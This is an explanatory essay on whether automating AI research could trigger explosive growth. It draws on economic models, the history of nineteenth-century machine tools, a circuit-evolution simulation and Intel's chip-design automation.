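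Tadepalli estimates how fast it shrinks using tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that AI completes half the time. Each time this length doubles, AI can take over about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people, Tadepalli calculates from the spread of lengths among METR's 96 test tasks. On the central estimates, AI takes over tasks 3.45 times as fast as an explosion requires, but efficiency improves only 1.07 times as fast as required. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs over plausible ranges. Tadepalli does not treat this figure as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy. A more reliable result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations.

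The calculation treats the length of a task as the only obstacle to automating it. If some short tasks, such as choosing which result to trust, are hard to automate, the human share will shrink more slowly than the trend in task length suggests. The model also counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for their experiments, so the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu study would be an additional constraint.

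### Work that has to happen in order

If research were fully automated, OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of some 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's systems. Chan and colleagues estimate that the company can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In one set of AI research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a person up to a working day.

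In the growth equation, the speed of progress is proportional to research effort raised to the power λ, however large the effort. At λ = 0.7, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 16,000 times as fast, so a year's progress would take about 33 minutes. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers this kind of extrapolation implausible. A company that doubles everything in its factory can at least double its output of the same goods, but a research team gains almost nothing by making the same discovery twice. Extra researchers therefore help only if they can do different useful work at the same time and combine the results.

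Trammell gives the example of a factory that wants to make robots faster or more cheaply. However many engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to find a possible improvement, install it and test it, probably several times. An accurate simulation of the production line would help by letting engineers test many changes at once. Trammell calls this "parallelization technology", his term for anything that lets researchers divide work, do it side by side, coordinate it and combine the results. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is another example. In his model, useful research effort is the smaller of the raw effort available and the amount this technology can absorb.

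Many computations in an AI training run must wait for earlier ones to finish. More chips allow more runs at the same time, but only faster chips or better methods make each run shorter. This is one reason to expect Ord's minimum length for a round of improvement. Developers can partly avoid the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but Chan and colleagues write that nobody knows how far this can go.

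The other limit is coordination, because a million AI researchers are useful only if they pursue different plans and learn from each other's results. Trammell expects them to be much easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy can start with everything an existing one knows. But copies also share biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Automation could therefore bring a large one-off jump in the number of researchers who can work together, but that number would still have a limit, and raising the limit would take further research.

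Whether an explosion follows depends on how quickly that number rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases, and the example from the growth equation can put figures on them. In that example, each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, and growth stays steady if useful effort rises by 64 per cent.

| Rise in the number of researchers who can usefully work at once, per doubling of efficiency | Result |
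|---|---|
| 100 per cent or more | Growth accelerates as in the standard model |
| Between 64 and 100 per cent | Growth still accelerates, but more slowly |
| 64 per cent | Growth is exponential, though perhaps faster than before automation |

Below 64 per cent, growth would slow. Historical estimates of r can't show which case applies, because research staffs have never grown fast enough to test the limit. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint.

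To find out, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. At some size, extra agents would mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far investment can raise that size. The time is fixed because the problem itself gets harder over a longer period, which would look like a limit on working in parallel. Even a clear result might not apply to the largest models, whose experiments take months instead of minutes.

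### Industries that improve one another

Every bottleneck described so far depends on something staying fixed, usually the stock of chips. Over a longer period, the chip-design and chip-production loops can add to the software loop, and income from AI can pay for more chips.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) combines loops by multiplying the strengths of the links along each loop, then adding up the results. If 1 per cent better algorithms make AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and 1 per cent more capable AI finds improvements 0.8 per cent faster, that loop has a strength of 0.4. Better algorithms also affect the search for further ones directly, with a strength of 1−β, or 0.5 in the earlier example. The total is 0.9, and growth slows because acceleration requires more than 1. Because the strengths multiply, a shortage of people, data or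 compute that weakens one link weakens the whole loop. The links can also change over time, so a loop may accelerate for a while and then stall.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate whether AI progress today could accelerate by itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems. For that to happen, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They put the actual gain at about 9 per cent since companies introduced coding agents, though it has been rising.

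*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the whole economy. In its model, advances in one field of research make research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

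Two industries can pass this threshold together when neither would alone. Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in software gives software research 0.7 of the extra effort it needs to keep growing steadily, and chip research 0.4. A 1 per cent improvement in chips gives chip research 0.7 and software research 0.4. If only one field improves, it gets 0.7 of the effort it needs and slows down. If both improve by 1 per cent, each gets 1.1 times what it needs, and both accelerate. An estimate of r for software alone can understate the chance of an explosion because it leaves out the effects of better chips and higher spending.

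In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of every other sector leads to a singularity within six years. Their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains the assumptions. If automation advanced equally in every sector, growth in the model would become explosive once AI did 13 per cent of tasks, and 8 per cent would be enough to double the long-run growth rate of output. Automating research on computer hardware has several times the effect of automating the production of ordinary goods, because returns have diminished less in hardware than elsewhere.

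These low thresholds depend heavily on how the model combines tasks. It uses the middle case, σ = 1, in which enough AI labour on a few tasks can make up for a shortage of people on all the others. If AI does 5 per cent of the tasks and its output there rises a millionfold, total output doubles, and it can keep rising without limit as AI output grows. Under Amdahl's law, the same automation could never raise output by more than about 5 per cent. Most real industries probably lie between the two, and the economists consider bottlenecks important to AI's effect on the economy. They show that growth can still become explosive with bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, as in Tadepalli's model, but the six-year figure comes from the version without bottlenecks.

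It also starts at a point when AI already does all software research, so it does not predict a singularity within six years of today. The economists write that just above the threshold, output may take many decades to become infinite, as in Moravec's equations. A literal singularity would also have to meet Ord's condition of infinitely many rounds, but only a few rounds of investment in new chip factories would fit into six years.

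## Building new tools from old ones: machine-tool history and a simulation

Growth models assume that a tool can help make a better one. In the decades after 1775, British workshops moved from hammers, chisels and files to machine tools, which cut and shape metal for other machines, and the machines became far more accurate. This improvement is puzzling because a machine's faults tend to carry over into whatever it makes. A lathe, which turns a piece of metal against a cutting tool, cuts an uneven screw if the screw that moves its tool is uneven. If each machine were a slightly worse copy of the last, accuracy would fall with every generation.

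### How accuracy can increase

Engineers need flat surfaces to test lathe beds, valves and sliding parts. A workshop without a flat surface can make one using three iron plates. A worker smears one plate with colour, rubs a second against it to mark the high spots, and scrapes those spots away until the two plates touch everywhere. The third plate is needed to expose errors because, as the Science Museum Group's *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box* explains, two plates can fit perfectly when one bulges and the other is hollow.

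The London lathe-maker Charles Holtzapffel, in *Turning And Mechanical Manipulation*, set out the procedure in the 1840s. The worker first brings plates A, B and C close to flat with files and a straight-edge, and then works through these steps:

1. Choose two plates that seem to have the same error, say A and B, and remove metal equally from both until they fit.
2. Fit C to A, then try C against B. If A and B were flat, C would now fit B as well. It almost certainly doesn't.
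3. Do the same with A and C as the pair and B as the check, then with B and C as the pair and A as the check.
4. Repeat the cycle until each plate fits both of the others.

Suppose A bulges by two thousandths of an inch in the middle. If B and C both fit A, both are hollow by two thousandths, and putting them together leaves a gap of four thousandths. The third comparison therefore shows, at twice its size, an error that the first two did not reveal. If a, b and c are the heights of the bulges, with hollows counted as negative, the three fits require a + b = 0, a + c = 0 and b + c = 0. Only a = b = c = 0 satisfies all three. The plates can still share a twist, with two opposite corners raised, but a straight-edge laid along the diagonals reveals it.

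None of the plates has to be flat at the start, and the scraper is a much cruder tool than the plate it produces. The accuracy comes from comparing the plates and from the worker's patience. Holtzapffel advised workshops to set one finished plate aside as a standard, because copying a good plate is far easier than making the first three.

Lathe-makers had a similar problem with the lead screw, which turns in step with the work and moves the cutting tool along it. The London engineer Henry Maudslay made his first lead screws without copying an older one, by pressing a slanted knife against a turning cylinder of soft metal or wood. The slant drew the knife along, so it cut a spiral. He then cut new screws with the lead screw turned end for end, or with different parts of it, to even out its faults. He also linked two screws so that the tool followed their average. Where one screw was two thousandths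 of an inch ahead and the other was one thousandth behind, the tool was only half a thousandth ahead.

Maudslay used these methods to produce a brass screw about seven feet long whose length was off by less than a sixteenth of an inch. Holtzapffel explains that Maudslay corrected the remaining error with a lever rather than with gears, which would have required something like a wheel of 1,000 teeth driving one of 999. He mounted the tool on the lever's short arm. The long arm, ten times the length, slid along a straight bar beside the lathe. When the bar was parallel to the tool's path, the lever had no effect. Tilting the bar by five-eighths of an inch over its whole length gradually pulled the tool back by a sixteenth, so the new screw came out the right length. Any mistake in setting the bar moved the tool by only a tenth as much.

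This method removes only errors that somebody can measure, and a straight bar spreads the correction evenly, so it can't fix local faults. Maudslay and his friend Barton, who used a different method, each made a 15-inch screw. The two screws matched along their whole length, and both men considered them perfect. In 1810 the instrument maker Edward Troughton examined them through microscopes and found errors of every kind. The two men tried again only after this, and they eventually succeeded. Their progress had been limited by measurement, since they had no reason to improve screws that seemed perfect.

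### From Watt's cylinders to Maudslay's workshop

James Watt had the idea for his improved steam engine in 1765, but for ten years he could not get a cylinder round enough to hold steam. According to Roe's *English and American Tool Builders* (1916), one 18-inch cylinder was three-eighths of an inch out of round. Watt tried to seal the gaps with cork, oiled rags and old hats. In 1769 the engineer John Smeaton designed a boring machine that carried its cutter on the end of a long bar, but that end had no fixed support, so the cutter tended to follow the crooked hole left by the casting. In 1774 the ironmaster John Wilkinson ran a heavier bar through the cylinder and supported it at both ends. Two years later, Watt's partner Matthew Boulton reported that the error in a 50-inch cylinder was everywhere less than the thickness of an old shilling. The accuracy of the hole now depended on the bar,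 and it is much easier to make and check a straight bar than a straight hole.

The Science Museum Group's *Cast iron boring bar and boring head* says the engine's success depended entirely on such accurate boring. The engines soon helped Wilkinson too, who bought the first one built at Boulton and Watt's Soho works to blow air into his furnaces. But he bored the cylinders with water power. Grace's Guide's *Early Boring Mills* records that Boulton and Watt first tried a boring mill driven by a steam engine at Soho in December 1796. It shook badly, and they spent years modifying it. In October 1799 they started up a rebuilt version, which took 27 and a half days to bore its first cylinder. Boulton and Watt had taken about two decades to get from the first good cylinder to an engine at their own works that bored cylinders for other engines.

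Maudslay's workshop had shorter loops. His lathe of about 1797 needed a different lead screw for each thread spacing. By about 1800 he had a lathe with one lead screw and 28 interchangeable gears, so a single good screw could produce many others. Some of these went into measuring instruments. *Henry Maudslay & the Pioneers of the Machine Age* (Cantrell and Cookson, 2002) describes a micrometer that he used to settle disputes about size. Its screw had 100 threads to the inch, so a full turn moved the jaws a hundredth of an inch. Maudslay could read a hundredth of a turn on the scale, which corresponded to a ten-thousandth of an inch. Better screws made possible the better measurement that the 1810 test had shown he needed.

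The improvements also spread through people. Richard Roberts worked for Maudslay from 1814 to 1816, Joseph Clement from about 1815 to 1817, Joseph Whitworth around 1826 and James Nasmyth from 1829. Roberts built a machine for planing metal flat in 1817. Clement extended Maudslay's standard screw threads, and Whitworth later standardised threads across England. According to the Linda Hall Library, Maudslay's flat surfaces were accurate to a thousandth of an inch, and Whitworth's were a hundred times more accurate. Maudslay's works in turn used machines made by Roberts and Whitworth. As Cantrell and Cookson note, knowledge in this trade advanced much faster than anyone could publish it, so young engineers learned by moving between workshops. As at Acorn, better machines and better-trained people therefore arrived together.

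Roe describes a burst of invention followed by slower progress, rather than continued acceleration of the loop. He writes that a machinist's equipment in 1775 was practically what it had been for generations, and that most of the change came between about 1800 and 1840. By 1850 the equipment was substantially that of 1915, with many refinements but few new principles still to come. However, Roe is judging kinds of machine and has no figures over time for precision or output, which may have kept rising quickly. He attributes the burst partly to accumulated experience, which belongs to the loop, and partly to new demand from textile mills, steam engines and railways, most of which came from outside it.

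Histories like these also favour success. Much of what later writers know about the early toolmakers comes from the Victorian biographer Samuel Smiles, on whom Roe drew freely. According to Cantrell and Cookson's book, Smiles liked stories of triumph over adversity and left out engineers who did not suit him, and few engineering firms' records survive from before 1850.

The slide rest shows that a better tool does not always speed up further progress right away. It clamps the cutting tool and moves it by screws, so the worker no longer has to hold it steady. Forms of it existed in the fifteenth century, and French ornamental turners used it in the eighteenth, though many writers credit Maudslay with inventing it. One of the most important parts of the later loop was therefore available some three centuries before Maudslay made it standard equipment in his works. The slide rest first needed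 strong metal lathes and customers who would pay for accurate parts.

### One tool industry, many customers

Until about 1840, most machinery makers in the United States built many kinds of machine for nearby customers, and a textile-machinery works might also build locomotives. Railways then cut the cost of transport, so firms could specialise in a few machines and sell them over a wide area. *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (Rosenberg, 1963) traces how methods passed from one industry to another after this change.

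Gunmakers were forging metal parts in shaped dies by 1827, and sewing-machine makers began using the method in 1856. Around 1873 a foundry foreman who had once worked in firearms introduced a mould-making press at a sewing-machine company. The first Columbia bicycles were made in a corner of a sewing-machine factory in Hartford, Connecticut, in 1878. Bicycles needed ball bearings with hardened, almost perfectly round balls, which only grinding machines could finish accurately enough. Locomotive builders adopted the lathes that toolmakers had developed for bicycle hubs. When demand for bicycles fell, some of their manufacturers began making cars, and after 1900 the car industry bought 25 to 30 per cent of all machine tools.

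Rosenberg called this "technological convergence". Guns and bicycles have little in common as products, but their makers faced the same problems in cutting and shaping metal. Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned*, applies the idea to computing and stresses that competing toolmakers built up shared knowledge. A toolmaker who solved a problem for one industry could sell the solution to another.

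Selling to many industries also made more inventions worth paying for. Suppose a new machine costs $50,000 to develop and saves each factory that uses it $5,000. Two gun factories would save only $10,000 between them, so the project would lose money. Thirty factories in several industries would save $150,000. Each new industry brought harder problems, and older customers could then use the tools that solved them. The American toolmakers grew by selling their tools, unlike Hanson's imaginary company UberTool, which tries to grow by keeping its tools to itself.

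These cases show how skills spread, but not how much of the industry's progress came from toolmakers using their own tools. Makers of guns, bicycles and cars paid for much of the work, so outside demand could account for much of the growth. McDougall (1966), in *Machine Tool Output, 1861–1910*, describes the data problem as formidable, so statistics are little help. Thomson, in *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*, also finds that many types of firm, not just specialised toolmakers, invented and sold machine tools.

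### Circuits built from circuits

A simulation avoids some of these difficulties because its designers can run it many times and change one condition at a time. *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak 2004; final version 2006) used logic circuits as its technologies. These circuits turn inputs of 0 and 1 into outputs of 0 and 1. Most runs began with a single component, the NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both its inputs are 1.

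At each step, the computer picked between 2 and 12 existing components, wired them together at random, and compared the resulting circuit with a list of useful functions, such as adding two numbers or checking whether they were equal. It kept the circuit as a building block if it came closer to one of these goals than any existing circuit, or if it did the same job as an existing one with cheaper parts. The computer could therefore keep a circuit that didn't fully meet any goal. One such circuit got only some of the digits right when adding, and a later circuit included it along with extra parts that corrected the rest.

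Within 250,000 steps, various runs had produced circuits that added two 4-bit numbers (numbers with four binary digits) or tested them for equality. With a shorter list of goals chosen to lead towards addition, the computer found a circuit for adding 8-bit numbers within 64,000 steps. An 8-bit adder has 16 inputs and 9 outputs, and more than 10^177,554 functions have that many inputs and outputs, so blind search would have had practically no chance of finding it. Progress came in bursts. For example, once the computer had a circuit for "or" with two inputs, versions with three, four and five inputs soon followed. A few circuits became parts of many others, but most were used in few or no later circuits.

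Arthur and Polak then removed the full adder from the shorter list of intermediate goals. A full adder adds two binary digits and a carry from the previous column. Without this goal, the computer failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. Replacing the intermediate goals with random functions of the same size also made the results worse, so the goals had to be useful parts of the later circuits.

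Wilkinson's boring mill fits this pattern, since he developed his method for making cannon, which brought in money before anyone used the method for steam engines. But Arthur and Polak wrote the list of goals themselves, and chose the shorter list because they considered its functions useful for building adders. They acknowledge that real inventors have no such list and rarely combine parts at random. The simulation therefore shows that rewarding intermediate steps can make a complex invention reachable, but it doesn't show how often real markets reward the right steps.

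The simulation also leaves out half of a tool-making loop, because its library of parts grows but the computer's search method stays the same throughout. Real adders help engineers design chips, as parts of the computers that run chip-design software, but a simulated adder never helps the computer design the next circuit.

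## Computers that design computers: chip-design software since the 1970s

Unlike in the simulation, each generation of real circuits helps to produce the next, through electronic design automation (EDA). In a Purdue University lecture, *Design Complexity and Need for EDA*, Raghunathan represents the industry as a short computer program, an endless loop whose only instruction is to design the next chips with today's computers. If better tools for making tools always made progress accelerate, we should see that acceleration over the several decades this loop has run.

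### From a description to a drawing

A chip designer starts with a description of what the chip should do at each tick of its clock and ends with a drawing that a factory can print onto silicon. The designer has to turn the description into a network of logic gates, each built from a few transistors that act as switches, then place every gate on the chip and wire it to other gates. The designer also has to check that signals arrive before the next tick and that the circuit matches the description.

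In *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel*, Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe how software took over these steps at Intel, the American processor company where they had all worked.

| Step | Intel's method in the 1970s | What software took over |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the chip's behaviour | Circuit diagrams in pencil | From the 286 processor (1982), design started with a program that behaved like the chip |
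| Turn the description into gates | By hand, transistor by transistor | Control circuits, on the 386 (1985) and 486 (1989) |
| Place and wire the gates | Draughtsmen drew the shapes, and computers stored and checked the drawings | Control circuits, on the 386 and 486 |
| Check timing | Mostly by testing finished chips | The search for slow paths, on the 386 |
| Check correctness | By hand, with simulations of up to a few hundred transistors | Simulation of the chip's behaviour on the 286, and mathematical comparison of circuits with the description on the Pentium (1993) |

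At each level, software that found mistakes usually came years before software that did the design work, because checking was the most painful task. In the mid-1970s Intel wrote a program to simulate its 8086 processor gate by gate, but the attempt failed. The designers had used clever circuits that matched no standard gate, so the program swamped them with irrelevant warnings, and they went back to writing models in ordinary programming languages. For the 286, they wrote the model first, translated it into circuit diagrams by hand, and simulated both to check that they matched at every clock tick.

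Engineers still worked out timing by trial and error. They slowed the clock of a finished 286 until the chip worked, then sped it up again and lengthened individual ticks to find which circuit was too slow. Other companies that made the 286 soon found ways to speed it up, which alarmed Intel. Intel responded with software that searched circuit diagrams for slow paths, and first used it on the 386.

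Albert Yu, who managed Intel's processor division, thought the company needed new design tools to bring out a new processor every two years. He found them at the University of California, Berkeley. One Berkeley program, TimberWolf, arranged gates on the chip by simulated annealing. This method tries random moves and keeps those that improve the layout. Early on, it also accepts some that make the layout worse, so that it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre arrangement. Intel ran TimberWolf on an IBM 3081 mainframe, which had enough spare computing time for engineers to keep searching for better layouts.

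The 486 had 1.2 million transistors, over four times as many as the 386, and reused much less of its predecessor. Roughly 100 people eventually designed it. The old methods would have required far more, and Intel doubted that it could find, train, pay and manage them. It therefore built a system that turned a written description into a finished layout without a hand-drawn diagram. The system handled only control logic, the irregular circuits that direct the rest of the chip. People still designed the arithmetic circuits by hand to make them small and fast.

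According to Gelsinger and colleagues, the system needed a new kind of circuit that suited standard gates, a language precise enough for software to translate, and the Berkeley software, and none of these alone could have transformed productivity. Building the system also took a lot of human work. Intel moved 15 engineering posts from the processor project to the software group, stationed an engineer at Berkeley for two years, and relied on code written by graduate students. Getting Intel's project groups to share one library of standard gates was among the hardest jobs, because each group wanted its own gates.

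Once software could handle the control logic, the arithmetic circuits became the bottleneck on the Pentium. The layout staff had a new editing program but kept working in their old way. Basic training in the program, along with some extra tools, tripled their productivity within weeks.

From the first Intel processor in 1971 to the Pentium, the transistor count rose from 2,300 to 3.1 million, doubling about every 2.1 years. Gelsinger and colleagues write that hiring alone could never have kept up with this growth. They describe their own achievements, partly from memory, and have no comparison with a team that lacked the tools. Their account is good evidence of what the software did, but not of how much it sped up progress.

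### Simpler rules and more designers

In the 1970s a chip designer usually had to understand how the factory made chips. Carver Mead taught the basics of industrial practice to students at the California Institute of Technology, and some of them went on to design successful chips. Lynn Conway, who worked at Xerox, recalls in *The MPC Adventures* that their success suggested to Mead that much simpler design methods were possible. She and Mead set out to create methods that any designer of digital systems could learn easily.

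According to Cadence, which makes chip-design software, Carver Mead and Lynn Conway separated design from manufacturing by simplifying the layout rules and the timing model. Their layout rules gave the smallest allowed widths and gaps as multiples of one basic length, so designers needed to know little about the factory's process.

Their textbook came out in September 1979, and 12 universities began courses based on it that month. *VLSI Timeline* records that 124 designers at these universities submitted 82 projects by 4 December. The organisers combined the projects on shared wafers, the discs of silicon on which factories print chips, so each project used a small part of a production run. The finished chips arrived 29 days after the deadline.

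The book also influenced professionals, including the engineers who wrote Intel's early models. Circuits designed with the simpler rules often fit less into the same space than the clever circuits they replaced. But the rules let many more people design chips, and software could take over more of the work because the circuits were regular. Gelsinger and colleagues credit the combination of standard gates, design languages and automatic synthesis with letting companies design chips without owning a factory. Much of this gain came from agreeing on restrictions, which did not require faster computers.

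### The cost of a chip without better tools

*International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Design* (2001), part of the chip industry's official technology forecast, put the cost of designing a chip for a handheld organiser at about $15 million in 2001. It estimated that the cost would have been $342 million without the design innovations made since 1993.

The ITRS had to model a hypothetical industry to get the second figure. It started from the market researchers Gartner/Dataquest's estimate that a designer completed 4,000 gates a year in 1990, and raised that number by an estimated percentage for each innovation.

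| Innovation | Year | Gates per designer per year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1990 | 4,000 |
| In-house software for placing and wiring gates | 1993 | 5,550 |
| "Tall-thin" engineers, who follow a design through many stages | 1995 | 9,090 |
| Reuse of small blocks of circuitry | 1997 | 40,000 |
| Reuse of large blocks | 1999 | 56,000 |
| Tightly linked tools from description to layout | 2001 | 91,000 |

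The organiser chip had 3 million gates. One designer would need 33 years to design it at 91,000 gates a year, or 750 years at 4,000. In the model, a designer with software cost about $460,000 a year in 2001. Multiplying that by the years of work gives roughly the two published totals, so the ratio between the totals is the 23-fold rise in estimated productivity.

Better design software accounts for only part of this rise. In the model, reusing blocks raised productivity sixfold, while the other three innovations together raised it less than fourfold, and one of those three was a way of organising engineers. Reuse saves work more by letting engineers use existing designs than by giving them better design tools.

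The estimates of productivity are also uncertain. A Japanese industry group put productivity at 6 to 12 times Gartner/Dataquest's figure for 1999. A company without the innovations would probably have made a simpler organiser chip, an alternative the ITRS mentions, rather than spend 750 designer-years on one, so $342 million overstates what the industry would have paid.

Later editions used other starting dates, so their savings are not directly comparable. The ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2009 Edition Design* (2009) put the hardware design cost of a portable consumer device at $15.7 million, compared with about $1.8 billion without the innovations of 1993 to 2007. For 2013, *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology*, by Kahng, Lee and Li, reports a cost of $45.4 million, including software for the chip, compared with $1 billion without the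 innovations since 2000.

*DAC 2011* (2011), a commentary by the market research firm Semico, reports complaints at a leading design conference that the ITRS cost chart used inputs from one company and showed the costs of a single design. Semico accepted that the data were accurate but not that they applied to the rest of the industry. Better data were scarce because rivals could use a company's design costs to help work out how far it could cut its prices.

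The lower figures are doubtful too. Kahng (2018) points out in *Reducing Time and Effort in IC Implementation* that the model always assumed enough future innovation to keep costs below several tens of millions of dollars. Real design costs rose far above these projections. We can use the model to see how quickly costs grow if chips get bigger and designers don't get more productive, but not to measure how much of the productivity came from faster computers.

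### The design productivity gap

In the 1990s SEMATECH, a research consortium of chip companies, warned that the complexity of chips was growing by 58 per cent a year while designers' productivity was growing by only 21 per cent. In SEMATECH's projection, which Raghunathan reproduces, a three-year design project needed 210 people in 1997 and would need 800 in 2002. After ten years at these rates, a team would have to be 14 times as large.

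Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, argues that the industry never felt the effects of the gap between chip complexity and designers' productivity, though he gives their growth rates as about 40 and 20 per cent. Foster (2021), in *Out of the Verification Crisis*, credits mainly better design automation and a market in ready-made blocks that companies could buy and reuse. A 2020 industry survey, reported in Semiconductor Engineering's *Productivity Keeping Pace With Complexity*, supports him. It found that designs had grown and design times had shortened while team sizes stayed about the same.

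Some of his other evidence is weaker. Foster (2017) says in *Trends in Functional Verification* that design productivity has grown by five orders of magnitude since 1985, based on the number of transistors factories produced and the number of engineers. By this measure, making a million more copies of an old chip raises design productivity. Even the number of transistors on one chip can overstate the design work. The 486's built-in memory, for example, repeated one small circuit about 65,000 times.

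The same presentation shows that the difficulty had moved to verification, which means checking that a design is correct. In 2016 verification took an average of 55 per cent of project time, and 69 per cent of projects finished late. Every extra bit of memory doubles the number of states a chip can be in, so engineers can test only a tiny fraction of them. Foster warns that verification effort is growing faster than chips are, and that the methods that closed the design gap won't be enough to close the verification gap.

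Kahng thinks SEMATECH's crisis did arrive, because design now costs so much that many designers can't use the newest manufacturing technology. Foster's surveys don't contradict this, since they cover the whole range of projects and Kahng is concerned with the most advanced chips. Designers also get less out of new technology than they used to. Kahng and colleagues report that since 2007 each new generation of manufacturing has allowed twice as many transistors in the same area, but leading processors have achieved only 1.6 times as many. Over five generations, that is a tenfold gain instead of a 32-fold one. SEMATECH was wrong about the size of design teams, but right that design would struggle to keep up with manufacturing.

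### Intel as a self-improving system

In 2010, the writer and software engineer Ramez Naam argued against an intelligence explosion, using Intel as an example. Faster chips gave Intel faster computers, which ran better simulations and took over more of the design work, so in his view Intel was already a self-improving system with superhuman abilities. Yet its growth slowed as it got larger. Naam concludes that this kind of feedback doesn't always accelerate without limit, because other forces slow it. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes this argument at length and agrees, adding that even a million times as many software developers would soon run short of hardware and energy.

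Transistor counts are a better test because a company's growth depends on its customers as well as its tools, but they also show no acceleration. Based on Gelsinger and colleagues' figures, the number of transistors on Intel's processors grew by about 44 per cent a year from 1971 to 1978, 38 per cent from 1978 to 1985, and 35 per cent from 1985 to 1993. Over those years, software took over one design step after another, and the computers that ran it became much faster.

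Bigger chips are harder to design, which slows progress. The essay *The Curve of Capability* notes that each generation of computers takes twice as much computing power to design in a given time. The requirement can grow even faster. Raghunathan points out that even efficient methods for many design problems take time proportional to the square of the chip's size, so a chip with four times as many parts needs 16 times as much computing. A computer four times as fast would then take four times as long to design that chip as its predecessor took to design the smaller one, unless someone finds a better method or splits the problem up. In Dvorsky and Naam's *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, Naam similarly says that exponential gains in computing power bring only modest progress on hard algorithmic problems.

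Eliezer Yudkowsky had replied to a version of the Intel argument two years before Naam made it. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that engineers who use computers are very different from engineers who run on them. If Intel's staff had to work with ten-year-old computers, he guessed, the next doubling might take 19 months instead of 18. With sealed computers from ten years ahead, it might take 17. But if the researchers were software, chips six doublings ahead would make them, and their progress, 64 times as fast.

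Computers that double in speed every 18 months become about 100 times as fast in ten years. If a hundredfold change alters the pace by only a month or so, as Yudkowsky guessed, the growth equation with λ = 0.7 gives computers a tool share of less than 0.02. He admitted that he had never worked at Intel and invited corrections from anyone who had.

A commenter called Jed, who said he had spent two years in Intel's process engineering, wrote in the discussion below *Sustained Strong Recursion* that he thought the time for a chip-design cycle was almost inversely proportional to computing power, so computers from ten years ahead would make it hundreds of times shorter. In practice, cycles had stayed about the same length because chips had become hundreds of times more complex. He assumed, however, that faster computers would not speed up the development of new manufacturing processes, which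 depends on physical experiments and limits how many transistors fit on a chip.

The Intel history contradicts parts of both accounts. Gelsinger and colleagues say that more computing power brought very significant productivity gains from the 1990s on, and that simulation still takes over 80 per cent of Intel's design computing. This makes Yudkowsky's guess look too low for design. But Intel also ran its simulations in parallel on workstations around the world, which contradicts Jed's claim that the company generally couldn't use more processors in place of faster ones. A hundredfold speed-up in design is implausible too, because people still wrote the descriptions, designed the arithmetic circuits and decided what to test.

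Spending gives another rough estimate of the tool share. In the ITRS's 2001 model, design software made up about a third of the combined cost of a designer and tools. If companies divide their money sensibly, and tools and people combine as in the growth equation, the tool share is also about a third. That is well below the threshold of 0.71 in the earlier example, and it covers design alone. The share in the whole loop was probably smaller, since progress also needed new factories and more and more chip researchers. EDA companies' revenue has been only a little over 2 per cent of the chip industry's, according to Kahng and colleagues, though a cheap tool can still be indispensable.

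Kahng and colleagues also ran a test that resembles Yudkowsky's thought experiment, but with old software instead of old computers. They ran three small designs through 2010 to 2015 versions of a leading program for placing and wiring gates. With an established manufacturing technology, the 2010 version's layouts used on average 13 per cent more wire and 9 per cent more power than the 2015 version's. With a newer technology, only one design was tested, and the two oldest versions could not produce a usable layout of it, leaving more than 5,000 violations of the factory's rules. Old tools may therefore seem almost good enough until engineers use them to design the next generation of chips. The test is weak evidence about the speed of progress, because engineers without the newer program might have found another way.

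Naam's example fits the growth model, in which a loop can run for decades without accelerating if tools contribute only a modest share of the work. It is much weaker evidence about a loop in which machines also do the people's share. Vinding's warning about other bottlenecks still applies to such a loop, and Intel's history supports it. When software took over control logic, arithmetic circuits became the bottleneck, followed by verification.

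Transistor counts are also not an exact measure of how strong Intel's feedback loop was. Manufacturing determined how many transistors were available, and better design tools helped Intel use them on schedule. If the tools had been twice as good, Intel might have employed fewer designers or made more kinds of chip, with hardly any change in the number of transistors per chip.

### Years for each round

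The loop is also slow. The 386 came out in 1985, the 486 in 1989 and the Pentium in 1993, so each round took about four years. Intel's seven main processors from 1971 to 1993 span only six rounds, and the number of transistors rose on average a little more than threefold per round.

Design took most of that time. The 2001 ITRS reported that manufacturing a chip with an existing process took weeks, while design and verification took months or years and were much harder to schedule. Once finished, a new chip could not help designers until it was in computers they could buy. Intel began the 486 project in 1986, a year after the 386 appeared, but its designers moved from mainframes to workstations only late in the project. They therefore gained little from the newest chip for most of that project.

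Good design software can also stay in use for a long time. Intel kept the design language it created for the 486 until 2005, and a program for assembling whole chips lasted almost as long. Engineers still start from the same kind of description as they did then, and tools that work from a more general description have not become standard in processor design. Replacing a language means retraining people and converting old designs, so switching to a better one may not be worthwhile in the middle of a project.

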